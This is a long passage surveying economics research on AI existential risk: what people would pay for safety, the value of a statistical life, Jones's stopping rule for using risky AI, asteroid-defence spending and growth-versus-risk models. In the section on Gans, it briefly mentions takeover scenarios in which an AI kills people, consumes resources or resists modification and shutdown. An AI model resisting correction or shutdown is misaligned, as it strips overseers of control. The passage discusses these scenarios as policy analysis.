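share kept = e^(−p × (v + g/ρ))

Here p is the risk, v is Hall and Jones's value of a year of life, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. Growth matters because it makes the future that people would lose much better. The baseline's g/ρ is 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10. The published shares imply a v of about 10.8, more than twice the 4.5 that a VSL of $10 million implies for someone with 40 years left. At 4.5, people would give up 77 percent instead of 87.5 percent, or 36 percent if there were no growth.

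These payments are less drastic than they sound because income would be growing fast. After seven or eight years of 30 percent growth, the 12.5 percent that people keep would exceed everything they consume today. People would also pay a lot to avoid smaller risks, giving up at least 12 percent, and 25 percent in the baseline, for a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and another 1 percent risk 50 years later. If θ is above one, they would give up almost everything to avoid extinction.

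Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. But they calculate only what people would pay to remove the risk completely, which nobody can offer, so their figures are an upper limit on justified spending.

### Guesses about the probability

All of these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and critics reply that no available estimate is reliable enough to use. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) examines three ways to justify a forecast. Insurers use past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because physics connects an asteroid's size to how often one that large hits the Earth, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament,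 the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

A good track record is also little evidence that a forecaster can judge very small risks. Someone who always rounds tiny risks up to 1 percent would score almost as well as a perfect forecaster, and by one common method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts are too high because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that a government must be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough.

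According to Stanford GSB, Jones replies that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify large spending, so nobody has to believe the risk is 90 percent. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that their conclusion holds without accurate estimates, as long as the risks are above some low level.

How low the risk must be for spending not to be justified depends on the budget. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year is justified only if it lowers the risk over a decade by at least 0.09 percentage points. The expert forecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, spread evenly up to 2100, comes to about 0.05 percent a decade, so that budget would not be justified even if it removed all the risk. The AI experts' 3 percent comes to about 0.4 percent a decade, and the same budget would have to remove more than a fifth of it. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would be worth spending on either estimate. Uncertainty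 about the risk is therefore a serious objection to spending hundreds of billions of dollars, but a weak one to spending a hundred times what the world spends now.

Lashkari raises the possibility that people dislike unknown odds as well as bad ones. They would then plan for the worst probability they found believable, and spend more than Jones's model suggests.

### Guesses about what the money would buy

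The effectiveness of the spending is even harder to estimate. Jones uses figures he considers plausible, without evidence from past safety work, and Lashkari's slides put question marks over the 0.01. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know today, and say their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This thought experiment clarifies their claim but gives no evidence for it.

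Guesses about how much risk spending can remove differ widely. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between building stronger systems, making them safer and serving customers. The company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and gives up about two months' worth of customer services. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent if the initial danger is greater. In Jones's baseline, by contrast, spending a full year of US GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Gan stresses that the model's results describe a scenario built on judgements about risk and are not estimates of real probabilities.

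More money could also do harm. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) points out that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse. The commenter would be very worried about how a budget of $100 billion a year would turn out. Safety research can also make AI more capable, which is part of the danger.

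It may also be impossible to spend so much on research alone. Lashkari notes that total investment in AI was only about 1 percent of US GDP, and that most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI. Much of the cost would then be lost growth, which rises with income, rather than researchers' salaries.

### Economists who doubt the danger

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper at a conference, questions whether AI would have any reason to kill people. In the usual story, a superintelligent AI kills everyone because it believes that people threaten its existence. Gans argues that AI is so valuable to us that we are not slowing it down, so we are unlikely to threaten it and it would have no need to kill us. He thinks the story works only if AI stops being valuable. Because the only known remedy is to slow AI down dramatically, he wants the argument for doing so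 to make sense first.

Gans's reasoning covers only one route to catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner describe another, in which an AI with goals that differ from ours could use up the energy and materials people need to live, without any fear or hostility. Usefulness also doesn't fully protect against the threat Gans describes. Shulman and Thornley point out that an AI could resist being modified as well as being switched off, and companies modify or replace valuable systems all the time.

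Gans's argument also does not apply to the first of the two dangers Jones describes, which is people using AI to do harm, for example by designing a deadly virus. Gans agrees that this danger is real, expects it to come before superintelligence, and wants it to get more attention. Judith Chevalier, an economist who also commented on Jones's paper, accepts that society should invest much more, but in *Existential AI risk* (2025) she doubts that people value protection from extinction as highly as the VSL implies.

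## Whether the value of a statistical life holds for a risk to everyone

Chevalier's doubt is hard to settle because nobody has measured what people would pay to prevent extinction. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, instead uses the VSL, which is estimated from workers and survey respondents who each face a small individual risk. The risk from AI may be a hundred times larger. An AI catastrophe would also kill people everywhere at once, and no country can buy protection for its own citizens alone.

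### The most a person can pay

Pega and colleagues describe a typical safety rule as cutting a person's risk of dying in the current year by something like 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the VSL by the risk works well at that scale but gives an impossible answer at a risk of 1 percent. If a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, as Jones estimates, the method implies they would pay 180 × 0.01, or 1.8 years of consumption, which nobody can pay out of one year's income.

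Hall and Jones's formula gives a realistic limit. At θ = 2, the benefit a person gets from a year's consumption c is ū − 1/c. Suppose the person gives up a share w of this year's consumption to remove a risk δ of dying at the end of the year. The benefit from this year falls to ū − 1/(c(1 − w)), a loss of (1/c) × w/(1 − w). In return, the person avoids a δ chance of losing the rest of their life. That life is worth 180 years of consumption, and at θ = 2 each of those years is worth 1/c on the same scale. The most the person will pay is the w at which the loss equals the gain:

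w / (1 − w) = 180 × δ

| Risk | VSL multiplied by the risk | Most the person would pay in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% of consumption | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% |

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk gives an almost exact estimate of willingness to pay when the risk is 1 in 10,000. The estimate is about a fifth too high for a risk of 1 in 1,000 and nearly three times too high for a 1 percent risk.

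Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, made this correction for the pandemic. They assumed a death rate of 0.81 percent, 14.5 years of life lost per death, and a value of six years' consumption for each year of life. Multiplying the three implies that avoiding the deaths was worth 70.5 percent of a year's consumption. Allowing for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last lowered this to 41 percent. For a death rate of 0.44 percent, the correction lowered the figure from 38 percent to the 28 percent given earlier. The years lost per death are few because Covid mostly killed old people. An AI catastrophe would kill people of every age, who have about 40 years left on average, so by the same method avoiding a 0.81 percent risk would be worth 66 percent of a year's consumption.

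All these payments fall in a single year. Hall and colleagues point out that a country could cut investment and spread the loss over time, which would bring the answer closer to simple multiplication. AI safety spending would probably work that way. Someone who paid for ten years to remove a 1 percent risk would give up about 15 percent of consumption each year, or 1.5 years' consumption in all, not far below the 1.8 that simple multiplication gives. The correction is tiny for a budget of 1 percent of GDP a year. The size of the risk therefore undermines the largest payments economists have calculated but hardly affects the case for budgets of around that size.

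### How the elasticity affects large payments

Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, explains that a person's VSL falls as they pay more, because each payment leaves them poorer and poorer people have a lower VSL. The VSL falls faster if its income elasticity is higher. He calculated this effect for someone with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a 1 percent chance of dying within the year.

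| Cut in risk | Would pay at η = 1 | At η = 3 | At η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

Even with an elasticity of 3, the top of the published range, the person would pay more than half of their money to remove a 1 in 100 risk. Hammitt finds a payment of $48,600 implausible. American households with incomes of about $62,000 spend $18,600 a year on housing and $7,200 on food, so paying that much would require extreme cuts in necessities.

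People may refuse to spend more than a fixed share of their income on safety. If that share were 20 percent, nobody would pay more than that for even a very large cut in risk, whatever the standard model implies. Or the model may be right, and people would sacrifice nearly everything. Hammitt cites a survey by Shrime and colleagues in which respondents imagined they had a fatal disease. On average, they valued an increase in their chance of a cure five times as highly as an equally large increase in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy. More than 60 percent of personal bankruptcies in the United States involve medical spending, so many people do go bankrupt for their health, though not always by choice.

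The limit on what people can pay also changes how much income matters. The next table uses Hall and Jones's formula to show the share of one year's consumption a person would give up, at today's consumption and at ten times that level.

| θ | 0.1% risk, today | 0.1% risk, ten times richer | 1% risk, today | 1% risk, ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 11% | 99% | 81% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% | 83% | 93% |
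| 2 | 15% | 68% | 64% | 96% |

To remove a 1 percent risk, the person would already give up most of a year's consumption today, so that share cannot rise much with income. For a 0.1 percent risk, the share falls by about a third if θ is 0.5 and more than quadruples if θ is 2. Ignoring discounting, the 0.1 percent columns also show what someone would pay each year to remove a 1 percent risk if they spread the payment over ten years. The dispute about elasticity therefore still matters for any realistic way of paying for AI safety.

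### Payment and compensation

*What is the meaning of (statistical) life?* (Colmer, 2020) argues that the usual estimates of the benefits of Covid measures are too low, not too high. The OECD traces the disagreement to the difference between what people would pay to remove a large risk and what they would have to receive to accept it. The two amounts are almost equal for a tiny risk, but the gap widens as the risk grows, because people can only pay what they have, while compensation has no such limit.

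In the example above, at θ = 2, a person would pay 15 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 0.1 percent risk and would want 22 percent to accept it. The gap is much wider for a 0.5 percent risk. They would pay 47 percent to remove it and would want nine times a year's consumption to accept it. Above about 0.56 percent, no amount of extra consumption in a single year would persuade them to accept the risk, because at θ = 2 the benefit from one year's consumption has an upper limit.

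The right amount depends on who is entitled to what. When a government taxes people to fund safety research, the relevant amount is what they would pay. But if a company exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, the compensation they would accept is arguably the fairer measure, and it is much higher.

People's answers about compensation are very hard to use. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment in which Chanel and Chichilnisky showed people a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and offered $220,000 to anyone who would swallow one. About half refused. At a VSL of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent, so a person who refuses has an implied VSL of more than $220 trillion. The same people presumably take larger risks for much less whenever they drive to a shop. Their refusals show real fear, but a government could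 not base a budget on them.

### Many deaths at once

Suppose one danger is certain to kill 200 people and another has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. Both have 200 expected deaths, so a government that multiplies expected deaths by the VSL would pay the same to remove either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who devised a version of this comparison, would remove the danger to 200 million people first, because he considers losing most of a country far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

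*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) collected 19 results from surveys that asked people to make risky choices about other people's lives. Respondents leaned towards the risk that could kill many people at once in 13 of the results and away from it in three. The other three were mixed. By this evidence, the VSL is, if anything, too high for a shared catastrophe.

But these surveys are a weak guide to extinction. Most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and they asked people to make the unfamiliar choice of what a whole society should do. Answers also depend heavily on wording. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they offered a choice between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78 percent of people took the gamble. When they described the same options as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain outcome.

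Another argument supports the opposite conclusion. Sensible people usually dislike gambles, and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies this to physics experiments that have a tiny chance of destroying the world. If a community would not accept the certain loss of the expected number of lives, it should not accept the gamble either. A risk of 2 in 100 million is about as small as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, but across six billion people it amounts to 120 expected deaths.

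People may also pay more to avoid dangers that frighten them. Hammitt describes a survey of about 1,500 people in Taiwan during the 2003 SARS epidemic. It gave a VSL of $3 million to $12 million, roughly 1.5 to 6 times the values from an earlier Taiwanese survey about fatal lung disease. He thinks dread and uncertainty could double the VSL or more, but he also asks whether answers given during an epidemic reflect considered judgement or panic. The OECD found no sign in its much larger data set that the VSL is higher for viruses or was higher in studies carried out during Covid, and it recommends no adjustment. Neither source reports that these reactions vary with income. If they don't, they change the VSL by the same proportion for rich and poor, so its income elasticity stays the same.

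### What extinction adds

Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of every individual. An obvious difference is that extinction also prevents future people from being born. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of whether a court could stop a dangerous physics experiment, prices extinction in two ways. At $5 million a life, the deaths of six billion people cost $30 quadrillion. At $129,000 for each year of life, with the population steady at six billion, each year the Earth has left adds $774 trillion. The second total passes the first after 39 years and keeps growing, so counting future people makes extinction far worse than the deaths alone.

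It is less clear how much concern for future people adds to willingness to pay, and the answer depends on income. *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending* (Houlden, 2021), an honours thesis, estimates that allowing for a small chance that a pandemic ends humanity raises what society would pay to prevent pandemics by only 6 to 10 percent, on Houlden's best guesses. The result depends heavily on how much people dislike inequality between generations. If our descendants will be far richer than we are, people who care about equality have less reason to make sacrifices for them. Fast growth from AI would therefore weaken concern for future people as a reason to pay, although it would not weaken anyone's interest in their own survival.

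Society also faces possible catastrophes other than AI. A 2015 paper by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, which Rheinberger and Treich mention, showed that judging each danger separately can lead to bad decisions, because money spent on preventing one is no longer available for the next. In the example above, a person would pay 47 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 0.5 percent risk from AI. If engineered pandemics added another 0.5 percent, they would pay 64 percent to remove both, not 94. It can then be best to leave one danger alone even though removing it would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. At budgets near 1 percent of GDP, this effect is too small to matter.

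### What governments spend on asteroids

Governments already spend money on one danger that could kill everybody, an asteroid impact. Chevalier uses asteroids as a test because a large one could cause extinction and because whoever deflects it protects every country. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of nearby objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015 with the DART mission, which in 2022 changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city.

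Her calculation compares the cost of this work with the American lives it can be expected to save over ten years.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a strike that could end civilisation | 1 in 700,000 |
| Yearly chance of a strike that could destroy a city | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance that a city-destroying asteroid hits the United States | 2% |
| Yearly chance of a strike that devastates the United States | 2.4 in a million |
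| Reduction thanks to NASA's work, a rough guess | one half |
| Reduction over ten years | 12 in a million |
| Expected lives saved among 340 million Americans | about 4,100 |
| Cost, on a generous estimate | $3 billion |
| Implied value of a life | about $0.75 million |

Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Chevalier concludes that the United States spends far less on preventing extinction than the value of a statistical life would justify.

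The gap may be smaller than it looks. The calculation counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Leaving out those strikes lowers the expected lives saved to about 2,400 and raises the implied value to $1.2 million. The assumption that NASA has halved the risk matters even more. DART moved an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, but deflecting one large enough to end civilisation would be much harder. If NASA's work has cut the risk from those larger asteroids by only a tenth, the implied value is about $6 million, close to Jones's figure.

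The $0.75 million is also an average cost per life saved. A government that spends sensibly buys the cheapest protection first and stops when saving the next life would cost more than the VSL, so its average cost should be below the VSL. Chevalier acknowledges that her estimate would rise if further spending bought less safety. The benefits will last well beyond ten years, though, which would lower it. The asteroid figures are therefore consistent with a value for extinction far below the VSL, but they don't show that the value is that low.

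Comparing Europe with the United States gives a rough check on the effect of income. Each covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so they face similar risks from city-destroying asteroids. European GDP per head is about half the American figure, and so are European estimates of the VSL. The European Space Agency's Hera mission, which will inspect the asteroid that DART hit, cost about $398 million over several years. Chevalier generously puts European spending at $193 million a year, against roughly $300 million in the United States, or about half as much per person. Spending is then roughly proportional to income, as it would be with an elasticity of one, but a comparison of two regions, whose budgets also depend on politics and space programmes, is weak evidence about η.

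One of Chevalier's explanations for the low spending is that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Yet she also cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it. That is evidence of concern, though respondents did not have to pay for the priorities they chose.

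People may also be bad at judging very small probabilities. The judge Richard Posner suggested that they might ask for no compensation for a tiny risk. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this as a basis for policy because a life is worth the same however unlikely it is to be lost. This explanation fits asteroids better than AI in one respect, since a 1 percent risk from AI over ten years is about 700 times the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid in that time. But the probability for AI is a matter of opinion, and Chevalier doubts that voters could tell whether their government was spending enough on AI risk. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the President had kept up spending on asteroids in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

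### Paying for a benefit that everyone shares

Most countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defense, although they are in as much danger as the United States. They have little reason to pay, because NASA's work protects them anyway. This free-riding makes a government's spending a poor measure of what its citizens would pay if every country paid its share. Countries and individuals had less reason to free-ride during Covid, because a country that bought vaccines could give them to its own people first, and people who stayed at home lowered their own risk most.

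The OECD's VSLs show how strong the temptation is. Suppose a measure would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 0.01 percentage points. At $8.5 million a life, this is worth about $290 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. At the world average of $2.7 million, it is worth about $2.2 trillion to all 8 billion people. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the world should pay for it, but the United States would lose by paying alone, and every smaller country would lose more. This part of the problem arises because the world is divided into separate countries, and it would exist even if they were all equally rich.

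Differences in income can make it worse. Chevalier points out that extra income now is worth more to people in poorer countries, so they have more to gain from developing AI quickly. If rich countries fund safety research, other countries can benefit for free. If rich countries slow AI down instead, others may speed up to take their place and cancel part of the reduction in risk. This speeding up matters mainly in countries that can build frontier AI, because a poor country that only uses AI can do little to raise the danger.

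The share of income that people in poor countries would give up depends on the elasticity, η. If η is 1, rich and poor could agree on a rule that cost each of them 1 percent of income. If η is above 1, people in poor countries would refuse some rules that people in rich countries accepted. In dollars, the gap is wide at any plausible elasticity. On the OECD's figures, the 0.01-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $850 to an American and $24 to a Tanzanian, or about $13 if the elasticity for poorer countries is 1.5. An agreement that charged everyone the same amount would therefore fail, and rich countries would have to pay most of the cost.

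Countries have cooperated on planetary defence. European governments paid for Hera largely to learn from an American mission, and NASA sent scientists to join the Hera team. But Chevalier notes that nobody had to give up much for planetary defence, whereas limits on AI would immediately cost companies and governments money, and international efforts to govern AI are new and controversial.

Growth could make cooperation between countries less necessary for some kinds of protection. If Americans become ten times richer, the 0.01-point cut will be worth about $2.9 trillion to them at an elasticity of 1, and the United States would gain by paying the $1 trillion alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, the cut would be worth over $900 billion, nearly enough to cover the cost. But if the measure slows the economy, its cost will also grow tenfold, to $10 trillion, and the United States would be willing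 to act alone only if the elasticity were above about 1.5.

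## How much risk people would accept for the growth AI may bring

Going without the most advanced AI may be the surest way to remove the danger, but people would lose the growth it could bring. Economists who weigh that growth against the danger reach very different answers about how much risk to accept. Much of the disagreement is over whether life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer.

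### Research as Russian roulette

Charles Jones studied this trade-off before AI was the obvious example of it. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016, imagines that each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by some fraction g, but it has a small probability π of causing a disaster that kills the generation that tried it. With v(c) as the value of a year of life in years' worth of consumption, research is worthwhile as long as

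g > v(c) × π / (1 − π)

Only v(c) changes as people get richer. If research raises consumption by 2 percent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, people should stop the research when v(c) reaches about 20. Today v(c) is 6, so they would stop once consumption had tripled if θ = 2, but only after it had grown about a million-fold if θ = 1. If θ = 0.5, v(c) falls as they get richer, so they would never stop.

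This simple model leaves out research that saves lives, such as vaccines and safer cars. When Jones adds it, growth slows but never stops, and society must divide its scientists between saving lives and raising consumption. As a society gets richer, each life is worth more, which favors life-saving work, but fewer early deaths remain to prevent, which favors consumption. β is the percentage by which the death rate falls when life-saving spending rises by 1 percent. If θ is above 1 + β, scientists should keep moving into life-saving work, and consumption might grow by 1 percent a year when 4 percent was possible. If θ is below 1 + β, they should move the other way.

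Jones estimates that β is at most about 0.29, so the dividing line is a θ of about 1.3. With v(c) at 6, that corresponds to an income elasticity of the VSL of about 1.45 today, near the top of the range that best fits the evidence for lasting growth. He sees the shift of research toward health as a sign that θ may be above the line. Health rose from about 7 percent of American research spending in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, and medical equipment and drugs rose from about 4 percent of US patents in 1963 to more than 13 percent in 1999. But he accepts that health spending may have grown for other reasons and led to more health research.

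### When to stop using AI

Jones (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ that everyone dies. People choose how many years to use it. When they stop, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

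One more year of AI gives people 10 percent more consumption in every later year. It also gives them a δ chance of losing all those years, each worth v(c) years of consumption. The number of people and the length of the future affect both sides equally, so they cancel. People should therefore use AI until

v(c) = g / δ

If δ is 1 percent, they should stop when v(c) reaches 10 ÷ 1 = 10. How long that takes depends on how fast v(c) rises from 6.

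| θ | v(c), with today's consumption set to 1 | Consumption when v(c) = 10 | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

At θ = 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, American GDP per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At θ = 2, people would accept no further risk once consumption had risen by 57 percent.

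The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. Since v(c) is already 6, people should not use the AI at all, whichever of the three values θ has. The answer changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent, and nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that. Jones says he made up both the 1 percent and the 2 percent.

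The rule can also be written in terms of the income elasticity, since v(c) grows in proportion to c^(η−1) when η is constant. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, it gives the following results:

| Income elasticity (η) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No stopping point | Unlimited | Approaches 100% |
| 1.2 | 12.9 times today's | 25.5 | 23% |
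| 1.5 | 2.8 times today's | 10.2 | 10% |
| 1.7 | 2.1 times today's | 7.3 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.7 times today's | 5.1 | 5% |

At an elasticity of exactly one, v(c) stays at 6 however rich people become, so if a gamble is worth taking once, it is worth repeating forever, even though the repetition eventually ends in extinction. Below one, v(c) falls as people get richer, and they become more willing to gamble. Jones calls a similar implication of his model "unappealing". This result is a reason to doubt either the low elasticities or the use of this rule at very high incomes. Within the plausible range of 1 to 1.5, the number of years of AI that the rule allows runs from ten to unlimited.

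Jones also points out that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. If θ = 2, a person with half the average American's consumption has a v(c) of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. A person with twice the average has a v(c) of 13 and would accept only up to about 0.8 percent.

The stopping rule overstates the benefit of AI in one respect, because it assumes that the economy would not grow without it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, allows for 2 percent growth without AI and spreads the risk over time. The result changes most at θ = 1, where the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. Assuming AI would bring 30 percent growth, the post also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only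 if θ is low and either people discount the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. This is probably because people with a high θ plan to use AI for only a few years, so they gain little from making it slightly safer.

### When AI also makes people live longer

The trade-off changes if AI also cures diseases. Jones uses a second model, in which people either adopt AI permanently or never do, and all the danger comes when they adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also fall by half. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

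| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At θ = 2 or 3, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite consumption. With θ = 2, the benefit of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would therefore make a year only a sixth better, while a lower death rate adds years worth at least 6 each.

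People would accept a risk of up to 25 percent for the lower death rate alone. Without AI, the death rate is 1 percent a year, and Jones discounts future years by another 1 percent, for a total of 2 percent. An endless stream of years discounted at 2 percent is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 of today's years. If the death rate falls to 0.5 percent, the total rate is 1.5 percent and the stream is worth 66.7 years. The maximum risk people would take for this gain is 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 percent. θ doesn't affect this result because consumption doesn't enter the calculation. At θ = 3, people would accept 26.5 percent, and the extra 1.5 percentage points come from faster growth.

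Jones describes longer lives and extinction as "in the same units", since both change the number of years people live. To a person who cares only about their own survival, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad, so AI is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of the first by more than it raises the risk of the second. For the same reason, the income elasticity matters much less when AI lengthens lives than when it only raises growth. People with a low elasticity would accept large risks for growth alone, but even people with a high one would accept a risk of extinction of about one in four for longer lives.

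But the 25 percent risk assumes that AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the same calculation would give 5 percent. If people discounted the future at 3 percent instead of 1 percent, halving the death rate would justify a risk of 12.5 percent.

Concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only more consumption, people who give the distant future great weight will accept almost no risk, since they have so much to lose. If it also lengthens lives, future generations gain too. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born every year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the number of people alive. Someone who counts all lives equally and doesn't discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent. In April 2024, Jones changed how the second model treats future generations,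 according to the list of revisions in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. His slides from August 2025 still give about 25 percent as the acceptable risk at θ = 3, and add that people would still take large risks with a social discount rate of zero.

A more serious limitation is that people in the model can only adopt AI now or never. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further. By his formula, if θ = 2, the risk is 10 percent, and AI would halve the death rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about half a percentage point. A large medical benefit is therefore a reason to take a large risk only if waiting would do little to reduce that risk.

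Finding cures may also not require the most dangerous systems. One question in the slides is whether companies could concentrate on narrow AI for uses such as medical research. If narrow systems could find most of the cures, longer lives would not justify the extra risk of building more general ones.

### The argument that growth shortens the danger

Jones assumes that the danger ends when people stop using AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) instead consider dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which would remain even if technology stopped advancing. Even a risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can make this happen sooner.

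Part of their argument doesn't depend on income. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology in which the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. The total risk is about 5 percent if the stage lasts 50 years, but only about 2.5 percent if faster progress shortens it to 25. As long as the danger depends only on what technology exists, moving faster through every stage lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

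The rest of the argument depends on richer people paying more for safety. In the model, a government divides what the economy can produce between consumption and safety, and new technology raises both output and danger. At first people are poor, so the government spends nothing on safety and the yearly risk rises. As they get richer, extra consumption becomes worth less to them and their lives worth more, so the government eventually spends a growing share of output on safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a curve economists use for things that get worse and then better as a country develops. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

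In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, which starts in 1949, θ is 1.5, the economy can grow by 2 percent a year, and the yearly risk today is 0.1 percent. The risk peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten dangerous years. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve clear, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

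The argument needs several conditions:

- Safety spending must be able to outpace the danger. If a society held its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety, the yearly risk would have to fall.
- θ must be above one. At θ = 1 the yearly risk falls too slowly to prevent a catastrophe in the end, and below one it never falls to zero.
- Governments must eventually respond roughly as the model's government does, and spend on safety until another dollar is worth no more there than in consumption.
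- Growth must speed up safety technology along with everything else.

The condition on θ can be restated in terms of the income elasticity, η = θ + 1/v(c). Since v(c) is about 6, θ = 1 corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.2 today. If the true elasticity today is one, θ is only about 0.83, and the government in the model chooses to live with a permanent risk. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, and faster growth can make it come sooner by moving the world from a poor but fairly safe state to a rich and dangerous one. With an elasticity of one or less, growth no longer makes the world safe, yet under Jones's stopping rule people with these preferences would accept almost any risk to get it.

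The danger may come from inventing something new rather than from technology that already exists. This is the case in Jones's Russian roulette and possibly in the training of a more powerful AI. A complete halt is then always the safest choice. If the halt isn't permanent, its effect on risk depends on whether making two risky inventions at once is more dangerous than making them one after the other. If both are equally dangerous, speed doesn't change the total risk unless policy changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, once a government is spending on safety, faster progress can lower the total risk even if simultaneous inventions are somewhat more dangerous. This result depends on safety measures that each cover many experiments, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses. It applies less to protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

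In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers the danger partly by leading governments to severely restrict risky technology sooner, so they are not arguing against regulation. They also accept that speeding up only the dangerous technologies could raise the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that developing protective technology a few years ahead of dangerous technology could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. In an updated version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

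### Whether safety would come in time

The argument can fail in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model. In one example, safety improves on a fixed schedule that faster growth cannot change. Humanity may survive if technology advances slowly enough for safety to stay ahead, but the chance of surviving forever drops to zero if technology advances faster than a certain rate.

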